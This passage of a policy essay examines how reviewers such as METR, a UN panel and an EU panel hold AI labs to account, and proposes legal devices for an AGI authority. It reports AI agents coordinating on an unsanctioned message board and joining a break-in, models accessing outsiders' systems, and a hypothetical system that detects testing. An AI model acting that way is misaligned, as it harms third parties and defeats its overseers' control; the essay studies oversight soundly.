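Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected a week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund) but not how much each had given or on what conditions. They stressed that this was no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They are not hostile to the panel, and Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

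The UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its members as serving in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, but Oweke points out that four of the 40 have their main job at a large American technology company. The EU's rules would exclude all four. One member in ten is not alarming, and a panel on AI can benefit from people with experience inside the industry. The bigger problem is that readers cannot tell how many of the other 36 have shares, grants or consulting contracts. The panel could fix this fairly easily by publishing members' declarations of interests, as the EU does. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

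Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel used evidence inconsistently. The panel warned in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. It could hardly have ignored this evidence, because the companies produce so much of what is known about frontier models. But it could have told readers who had produced each important result and whether anyone independent had repeated it.

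The report also handles disagreement poorly. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, yet the report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", without saying which points members rejected or how many members rejected them. METR documents disagreement much better in its reviews of companies.

It is somewhat unclear who runs the panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide it. Tucker and colleagues report that the office houses the secretariat anyway and has its own policies to promote.

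#### The September brief

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel blamed the Hugging Face break-in partly on neglect of basic cybersecurity. It also raised the graver possibility that current training methods lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

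Two months is very fast for an international scientific body. The panel managed it by issuing an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that its briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. This seems acceptable for the sake of speed, as long as the panel corrects any mistakes later.

The panel works from existing research, so OpenAI did not have to explain itself or answer the panel's questions. The panel is therefore not a forum that holds OpenAI to account under Bovens's definition. It is useful because it tells governments, including those with few AI experts of their own, what happened and how seriously to take it. Bengio sits on both panels, so when they agree, one does not provide entirely independent confirmation of the other.

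### METR's reviews

METR comes closer to a professional forum. Companies explain their reasoning to it, answer its questions and receive its judgement. But the companies take part voluntarily and set many of the terms.

#### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low sabotage risk, meaning the risk that they would act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company was practising for duties it might later accept under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). It published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

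METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review procedure in detail. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, a draft of the internal review, and samples of data from earlier tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist to confirm the assumptions its judgement would depend on. It then asked other questions, such as how the company had checked that its monitoring worked and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in interviews with key staff. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

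Anthropic also showed METR the passages it planned to remove from the public version and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered whether the company's reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced commercial secrecy and openness, and whether they affected any point on which the two disagreed. It found the cuts small and justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the removed material about how much more capable its newer models were, and Anthropic did so.

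This would have helped in the National Academies' dispute over the spent fuel report, because an outsider who has seen both versions can tell readers whether the missing parts matter. Readers still have to trust the outsider, but that is easier than trusting the organisation that made the cuts.

METR graded each disagreement as minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a particular claim, and critical if it would probably affect the conclusion. The published review lists nine minor disagreements and three significant ones. For example, METR thought Anthropic had not been clear enough about which tasks were too complex for Opus 4 to do while hiding its reasoning. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

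An earlier draft of the review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, which is what a good review should achieve. But readers learned only the number of issues, so they could not see how weak the original argument had been.

#### Reviews of successive versions

METR later became more open about this. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised text received on 3 March, and included an appendix on how the two reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a report on the risks of letting AI automate AI research. Readers could see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic revised its text, a comparison the National Academies do not allow.

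For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's unpublished evidence with its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, so METR did not rely entirely on what the company chose to show it.

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, extended the approach to four companies. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, and examined whether such agents could start running without permission. METR stated that none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Covering four companies at once makes METR a little less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

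#### More access, more redactions

In October 2026, METR published a much more critical review of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report from August, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

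Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

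Although the reviewers agree with the conclusion, it matters a great deal that they reject much of the argument for it. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, and a company that relied on the same argument next year could be badly wrong.

Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to the result. A model may well find errors that people miss, but one from the same company is poorly suited to finding a blind spot it shares with the models under review.

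By November METR had much better access. For two further publications, Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

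METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it admitted that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts would want to see it for themselves.

In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its own early warning threshold, judging it plausible that they already had.

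| METR's review | What METR saw | What readers could not see | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted drafts, internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic's answers to the checklist | Risk low; three significant issues |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Parts of Anthropic's report, but nothing from METR's review | Risk low; Anthropic's case inadequate |
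| November 2026, automated research | Private risk report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low; warning threshold plausibly crossed |

As METR's access improved, it could publish less of its evidence. Its judgement was presumably more reliable in November than in October, but outsiders had to take more of it on trust. An AGI authority would face the same trade-off with far more dangerous secrets. It could let a second group of reviewers see the unpublished evidence and report whether they agreed with the first group.

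#### Can METR afford to be harsh?

METR depends on the labs for access but refuses donations from their employees. It also works for the European Commission, which has legal power over the labs. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help its staff spot signs that models were evading human oversight. This gives METR some income that does not depend on the labs' goodwill. The contract would be even more valuable if METR could tell the Commission what it learns inside the labs, but its confidentiality agreements probably prevent that.

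In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. The essay responds to a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for such a job and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority METR has.

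METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, because auditors are not supposed to have lived with or dated the people they audit. That rule is sensible in accountancy, where many others can take over an audit, but in frontier AI it might leave almost nobody to do the reviews. METR could at least keep the people with the closest ties off each review and say publicly that it had done so.

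The reviews METR published after the essay count against the charge that it is too friendly to criticise. A captured reviewer would hardly have called Anthropic's case inadequate or suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. But in all three reviews in the table, METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right, or METR may have been willing to criticise the company's arguments but reluctant to reject its conclusion. Only a review of models that turned out to be dangerous could show which explanation is correct.

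Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank that shuts out its supervisors defies a regulator, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and face little more than bad publicity. METR also lacks the kind of regulator that backed INPO, though a lab that expelled METR would probably attract the AI Office's attention.

### Three responses to one break-in

The Hugging Face case makes it possible to compare the three reviewers on the same event.

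| | METR | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Investigation, August | Brief, 21 September | Special meeting, 9 October |
| Can it make a company answer? | Only if the company has agreed | No | Only through the AI Office |
| Who hears its findings? | The company and the public | Governments and the public | The AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| What can follow? | Bad publicity, or action by others | Action by governments | Tests of a model and measures against it |

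METR, the reviewer with the least formal power, reported first and in the most detail. It found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The EU's panel, whose warnings can trigger legal measures, met nearly three months after the break-in. The panel was only a few weeks old at the time of the attack, so the delay may shrink as it gains experience. But a panel that has to gather votes and work through an office will probably always be slower than a small organisation that already has people inside the labs.

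Speed and access are of limited use unless someone acts on the findings. On 30 September, METR's president described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). This resembles Bovens's diagonal accountability, since Congress can act where METR cannot. But he testified only because senators invited him, and they could as easily have invited somebody else.

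The EU has its own powers, but they may not apply to this case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. If it does not, even a unanimous alert about such a model might achieve nothing. METR, which has no legal powers, could investigate the break-in without first settling whether the Act applies.

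A review can also have effects that never appear in its findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

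The National Academies suspected that weapons designers catch many of their own mistakes this way. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth case without METR, but by August the case had gone unnoticed for seven months.

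## Making an AGI authority respond to its reviewers

In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary of its best-known safety study, four months after a panel of outside experts had criticised it. Three decades earlier, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme, had opposed a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered it anyway three months later, and the advisers' chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, eventually lost his security clearance. In both cases the agency had asked for the panel's opinion, and nobody seriously doubted the members' expertise.

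### A retraction in 1979 and a defeat in 1949

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. Most people who cited it had read only the executive summary. The summary put the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Critics objected that such comparisons counted prompt deaths but left out later deaths from cancer.

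Congressman Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, pressed for a review, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and an engineer from the electricity industry's research institute. The Lewis panel praised the study's methods but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The panel could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and it called the summary a poor description of the study. The NRC accepted these criticisms and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

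This was an easy concession, since no plant had to close. The panel had also warned that the NRC's research and regulation neglected small leaks and human error, which Rasmussen's team had identified as important sources of risk. This neglect was much harder to correct. Ten weeks after the retraction, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening and made it worse.

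After the first Soviet nuclear test, the Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946, about developing a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. That was about right, since the first hydrogen device was tested in 1952. But all eight members at the meeting opposed the effort, largely on moral grounds, and six of them warned that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. Truman also heard from military leaders, members of Congress and scientists who wanted the bomb. He was entitled to disagree with his advisers about which weapons the country should have, and he had no obligation to reply to them. The public could not read the committee's report until the 1970s.

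Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but kept his clearance as a consultant. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked it by four votes to one. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, but the majority based its decision on his character and associations. The US energy secretary voided that decision in 2022, citing a flawed process. It is impossible to know how many advisers kept quiet after seeing what had happened to him.

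The Lewis panel had three advantages that the advisers of 1949 lacked: a factual question, a public report, and a committee chairman in Congress who wanted an answer. Two cases are too few to show which mattered most, but a legislature can write the last two into law.

### How an executive can weaken its reviewers

#### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines for more than 60 years. As government lawyers pointed out in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), private insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines it recommends, and a federal programme for children buys from its list. The health secretary appoints its members. Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* explains that secretaries usually replaced a few members at a time and historically chose from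 nominees of scientific and medical organisations.

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He said he wanted to restore public trust. His appointees then voted to weaken recommendations on hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. It did not consult even the new committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress.

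ACIP's legal influence made it more valuable to control. An AGI authority's leaders would be similarly tempted to control a review panel if its favourable report automatically allowed them to launch a system.

Medical groups sued in July 2025 and, eight months later, won most of what they wanted. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January changes. The government appealed only the ban on the appointees. At a hearing in October, one appeal judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the ban. By then ACIP had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The CDC had renewed the committee until April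 2028, which cleared the way for Kennedy to appoint a second set of new members.

So the lawsuit undid several decisions but left the country without a working committee. It did not undo an earlier directive, from May 2025. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that the court could not review the directive unless it was final, and that even if it was, later decisions might have made the challenge pointless. An AGI authority that revised its decisions every few weeks could avoid court review in the same way, even unintentionally.

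#### The reactor safety committee

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards owes its legal position to a dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1956 the committee doubted that a proposed reactor near Detroit had been shown to be safe, but the Commission approved construction without publishing the committee's letter. The following year Congress made the committee permanent, required it to review reactor applications and required that its reports be made public.

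On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows and to focus it on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The committee must still review new reactors and proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Trump could not remove those duties because they are in a statute.

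The transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026) shows how the committee adapted. Everyone used to read each document, but now one member recommends whether it needs review. The committee holds far fewer meetings and starts its reviews earlier, in parallel with the NRC's staff. Its chairman, Gregory Halnon, said it would probably no longer look at some subjects it covered before the order. He also said the committee had been streamlining its work for years and the order had sped this up.

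Some of this is sensible. A safety concern is easier to fix early, and the vice chairman, Dave Petti, said that looking at a design as a whole took less time and complemented the staff's chapter-by-chapter checks. He still criticised some companies for weakening design requirements without good reason or marking so much as confidential that the committee struggled to write about it in public. But Halnon told the commissioners, who appoint the committee's members, "We are not a gate that you have to go through." He said the committee made its decisions independently, within constraints that included the president's order.

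Congress might now remove the protection that survived the order. A bill sponsored by Rep. Diana Harshbarger would have the committee review a licence application only if the NRC decided that it should, according to her office's summary, *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*. The committee could still recommend issues for further review. Harshbarger argues that the NRC has far more expertise than it had in 1957 and that reviewing every application causes delay. A House subcommittee approved the bill in July 2026, though the American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026) called it perhaps the most contested of the six bills approved. Harshbarger promised to work on Democrats' concerns before the next stage, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, from the office of Rep. Scott Peters.

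Her argument about routine applications is reasonable. But an agency that can choose when to be reviewed will be most tempted to skip review when it is in a hurry, as it was with the Detroit reactor.

### What the Supreme Court still allows

One answer is to forbid the executive to dismiss an authority's leaders or reviewers without good cause, but this has become much harder in the United States. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court regards an agency as exercising executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, for instance by issuing rules or suing companies.

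An AGI authority that licensed or halted companies' models would be doing that, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will, whatever its founding law said. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. Congress might model an AGI authority on the Federal Reserve and hope for the same treatment, but a new agency would have no such tradition. For now, an authority whose leaders the president cannot remove at will looks feasible in other countries but not in the United States.

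Reviewers might be easier to protect from dismissal. A panel that only advises does not issue rules or sue anyone, so the ruling may not apply to it, although the Court has not settled this. Congress could be more confident of that protection if it placed the panel in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot dismiss. Such a panel could inspect and report but could not itself halt a system.

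Congress can still regulate how agencies make decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, which stop an agency from acting with too few members present, and supermajority votes. A founding law could go further and forbid the authority to launch a system until a panel with a quorum had reported on it. A president who dismissed the panel, perhaps to free the authority from scrutiny, would instead stop it from launching anything. The ACIP case shows the drawback of this approach, since a committee that can't meet can't recommend flu shots. Senators who disliked the authority could block its launches by refusing to confirm new panelists, so the law would need to let members stay on until they were replaced.

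### Two proposals for auditing frontier labs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their computer security and internal use of models, not just their products. It ranks audits on four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Audits at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stopped being true, which makes sense when a company may change its model within days. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from careless auditing firms.

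Much of the pressure to respond to reviewers would come from boards, insurers, investors and customers. An AGI authority might have none of these, so the law would have to require it to respond.

A bill in Congress would create such obligations for companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess how well the company controls catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees that day and had not advanced further by early September, according to LegiScan's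 *US HB9925* (2026).

Supporters wrote soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, likes that verifiers could update their methods without waiting for Congress to amend technical standards. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of an earlier draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime".

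The bill gives verifiers an unusual reason to be strict. A verifier must lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. But the company chooses and hires its verifier, so a lenient one may win more business until something goes wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about an AGI authority, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. But several of its rules for making a reluctant organisation answer its reviewers could be adapted.

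### Six legal devices

#### Compulsory review

The founding law would have to say what triggers a review, and the trigger should be hard to dispute. If the panel reviews only "new systems", the authority could avoid review by calling its next model an upgrade. A set amount of computing power would be a clearer trigger, as would the first use outside a sealed laboratory. The FRONTIER Act also requires a verifier to report at least every six months, even if the company thinks nothing has changed. An AGI authority should likewise face reviews on a fixed schedule as well as at specific events, because some dangers build up between launches.

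#### Access by right

Under the same bill, a company must give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The company can impose reasonable security measures, but the verifier must describe any significant restriction in its report. A company that refuses access could pay up to $1 million a day.

A fine would matter much less to an authority, which would pay it with public money. Withholding approval when evidence is missing would be more effective, because the authority would delay its own launch by hiding things. Reviewers could still miss a well-hidden file, since no one can yet reach the top level of assurance that the auditors propose.

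#### Cleared reviewers

Reviewers need clearance to read secret documents, and Oppenheimer's case shows the risk of letting the agency under review decide who gets it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employment appeals board could not review the merits of the executive's refusal of a clearance, but it left room for Congress to allow such review. A founding law could therefore let a panelist whose clearance is challenged keep access while a judge reviews the case, unless there is strong evidence of espionage. It could also require a reserve of cleared reviewers so that removing one person would not stop the work.

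#### A right to publish

The FRONTIER Act requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and to explain its redactions. If federal or state law officers think the company has redacted too much, the under secretary decides. This could work when the government oversees a company, but an AGI authority could not fairly judge its own redactions. As in the spent fuel dispute, someone outside the authority would have to decide what to redact.

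If the panel needs permission to publish, the authority can block a report by doing nothing. The law could instead let the panel publish on the thirtieth day, except for any passages a judge had forbidden. No judge should be able to suppress the verdict or the number of members who dissented, because neither would help anyone steal or misuse a model.

#### A duty to reply

American transport regulators already work under such a duty. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot issue rules. When it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal to follow it. The public can read those reasons.

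The FRONTIER Act is faster. A company has 14 days to tell its verifier what it has done or will do about each recommendation, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether this is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Commerce Department a summary of the key findings that includes the verifier's opinion of its reply. Giving the verifier the final comment discourages polite replies that commit to no changes. The bill fines companies for failing to answer or for misleading the government, but not simply for disagreeing. However, the Commerce Department would write rules on when companies must take corrective action.

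A named leader of an AGI authority should have to accept or reject each finding and give reasons. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can close a qualified alert without explaining why.

#### Automatic referral to the legislature

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress would receive only a yearly report on safety incidents, without the companies' names, and a separate GAO report on the market for verifiers. This makes some sense when the executive is supervising private companies, but it would be a serious flaw if the executive's own project were the danger.

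An AGI authority's reviewers should send serious findings directly to the legislature at the same time as to the authority. The threshold shouldn't be too low, because a committee that received 50 warnings a month would soon stop reading them. METR's distinction between minor, significant and critical disagreements is a starting point. Legislators would need to automatically receive only the critical disagreements and any significant ones that the authority had rejected.

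A statute cannot make legislators pay attention to a review. In Congress, each chamber sets its own rules and can waive a promise to hold a hearing. Publishing the review helps, because legislators will find it harder to ignore a warning that voters have also seen.

### A safety case that fails review

Suppose an AGI authority has built a system to find and repair weaknesses in the national power grid, and wants to switch it on in 60 days. The authority has written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use. The central claim is that the system will not sabotage the grid. As evidence, the authority reports 400 tests in which the system had an opportunity to sabotage the grid and did not take it.

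A 12-member panel reads the system's written reasoning from the tests. In 90 of them, the system appears to have suspected that it was being tested, so those runs are weak evidence of how it would behave in real work. The other 310 are better evidence, but even a perfect record in 310 independent tests cannot rule out a sabotage rate of nearly 1% at the usual 95% confidence, and the system will make thousands of repairs. Ten members find the safety case inadequate, while two think that human checks on each repair make up for the weak tests.

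| Device | What happens without it | What happens with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review | The authority calls the system an upgrade and skips the panel | A launch without review is unlawful, and a court can stop it |
| Access by right | The panel sees only the summary, with 400 successful tests | The panel finds the 90 doubtful tests |
| Cleared reviewers | The members who could interpret the records may not read them | Enough members can read them, even if one loses her clearance |
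| Right to publish | The public learns only that a review took place | The public learns that the panel voted 10 to 2 against the safety case |
| Duty to reply | The authority notes the findings and carries on | A named leader must accept or reject them by day 14 |
| Automatic referral | Legislators hear about the dispute after the launch, if at all | Legislators have the report on day 0 and the panel's view of the reply by day 21 |

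The six devices depend on one another. If each independently worked nine times in ten, all six would work only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A review could still succeed after some failures, because a published report might reach legislators even if the formal referral failed. But without access, the panel would have nothing useful to publish, and the later steps would only spread false reassurance.

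With all six in force, the authority might reply that it will repeat the 90 tests in conditions the system cannot tell from real work, which would be a good outcome whatever the results. Or it might persuade the panel that the human checks are strong enough, in which case the reviewers would correct their view because the authority had to reply. The same procedure would also reveal whether a panel had misunderstood the system.

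The authority could also reject the findings on day 14, wait for the panel to object on day 21 and switch the system on as planned. Everyone would have followed the rules described so far, and the review would not have affected the launch. The law therefore also needs to let the panel delay a launch, though not forbid it. If at least two-thirds of the panel found a safety case inadequate, the authority could not launch the system for, say, 45 days after its reply, unless the legislature voted to allow it sooner. After that, the authority could proceed unless the legislature had voted to stop it.

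If a foreign power were attacking the grid, a 45-day pause could be worse than a small risk of sabotage. The law could allow an emergency launch for a week or two and require that the legislature receive the reasons the same day. Leaders would be tempted to declare emergencies, so a second declaration for the same system should require a vote.

Now suppose that the leaders are acting in bad faith and want the system so that they can use the grid to cut off their opponents' electricity. The panel may not discover this motive, since its job is to check tests. But the leaders would have to evade the review, withhold records or miss a deadline, and a judge with no technical training can recognise a missed deadline even if she could not judge whether 310 tests were enough. A competent authority acting in bad faith might still satisfy every requirement and launch a safe system for a terrible purpose,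 so the panel's approval should never count as approval of the purpose.

### What gives experts the right?

Finer, who wanted elected representatives to control officials, would have objected to much of this. Reviewers who can delay a system that an elected government wants hold some of that government's power without having to face voters. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned similarly when it held that officials who wield executive power must answer to the president. Panel members who dislike a government's defence policy could also find fault with every safety case that serves it, presenting their moral objections as technical ones, though the advisers of 1949 did not do this.

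Reviewers can reply, as Friedrich might have, that their findings help elected bodies exercise control. Udall could not have redone Rasmussen's calculations, but the Lewis panel gave him an answer he could use. If the legislature can overrule the panel by an ordinary vote, as it could in the grid example, the experts have not taken its power.

This reply is persuasive when the panel confines itself to matters of fact, but less so when experts decide how much danger is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act is open to criticism here because it defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and asks verifiers to judge whether a company has achieved this. Verifiers may be able to estimate the chance of a disaster, but it is a political question how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify that risk. For an AGI authority, the legislature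 could set the limit, for example a maximum yearly probability of an accident killing more than 50 people, and ask the panel only whether the evidence shows that the system stays below it. The estimate would often be very uncertain, and the experts should say so, as the Lewis panel insisted.

Even a panel that sticks to facts can gain more influence than the law gives it. A legislator who overrules a published warning will be blamed if something goes wrong, while one who heeds it will rarely hear about the benefits the country missed. Many will therefore defer to the panel, and its power to delay could become a veto in practice. Publishing dissents would help, because legislators who wanted to proceed could point to experts who agreed with them. It would also help to require the panel to estimate what the country would lose by waiting, or to say plainly that it had not done so.

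The opposite danger is that legislators ignore the reviewers. If the governing party controls both the executive and the legislature, its members may leave a damaging report unread to protect their leader. A founding law, backed by the chamber's own rules, could give the opposition some help, for instance by letting a third of a committee's members call the panel to testify in public. Those members could not stop the authority on their own, but the majority would have to vote against the experts' advice after hearing it.
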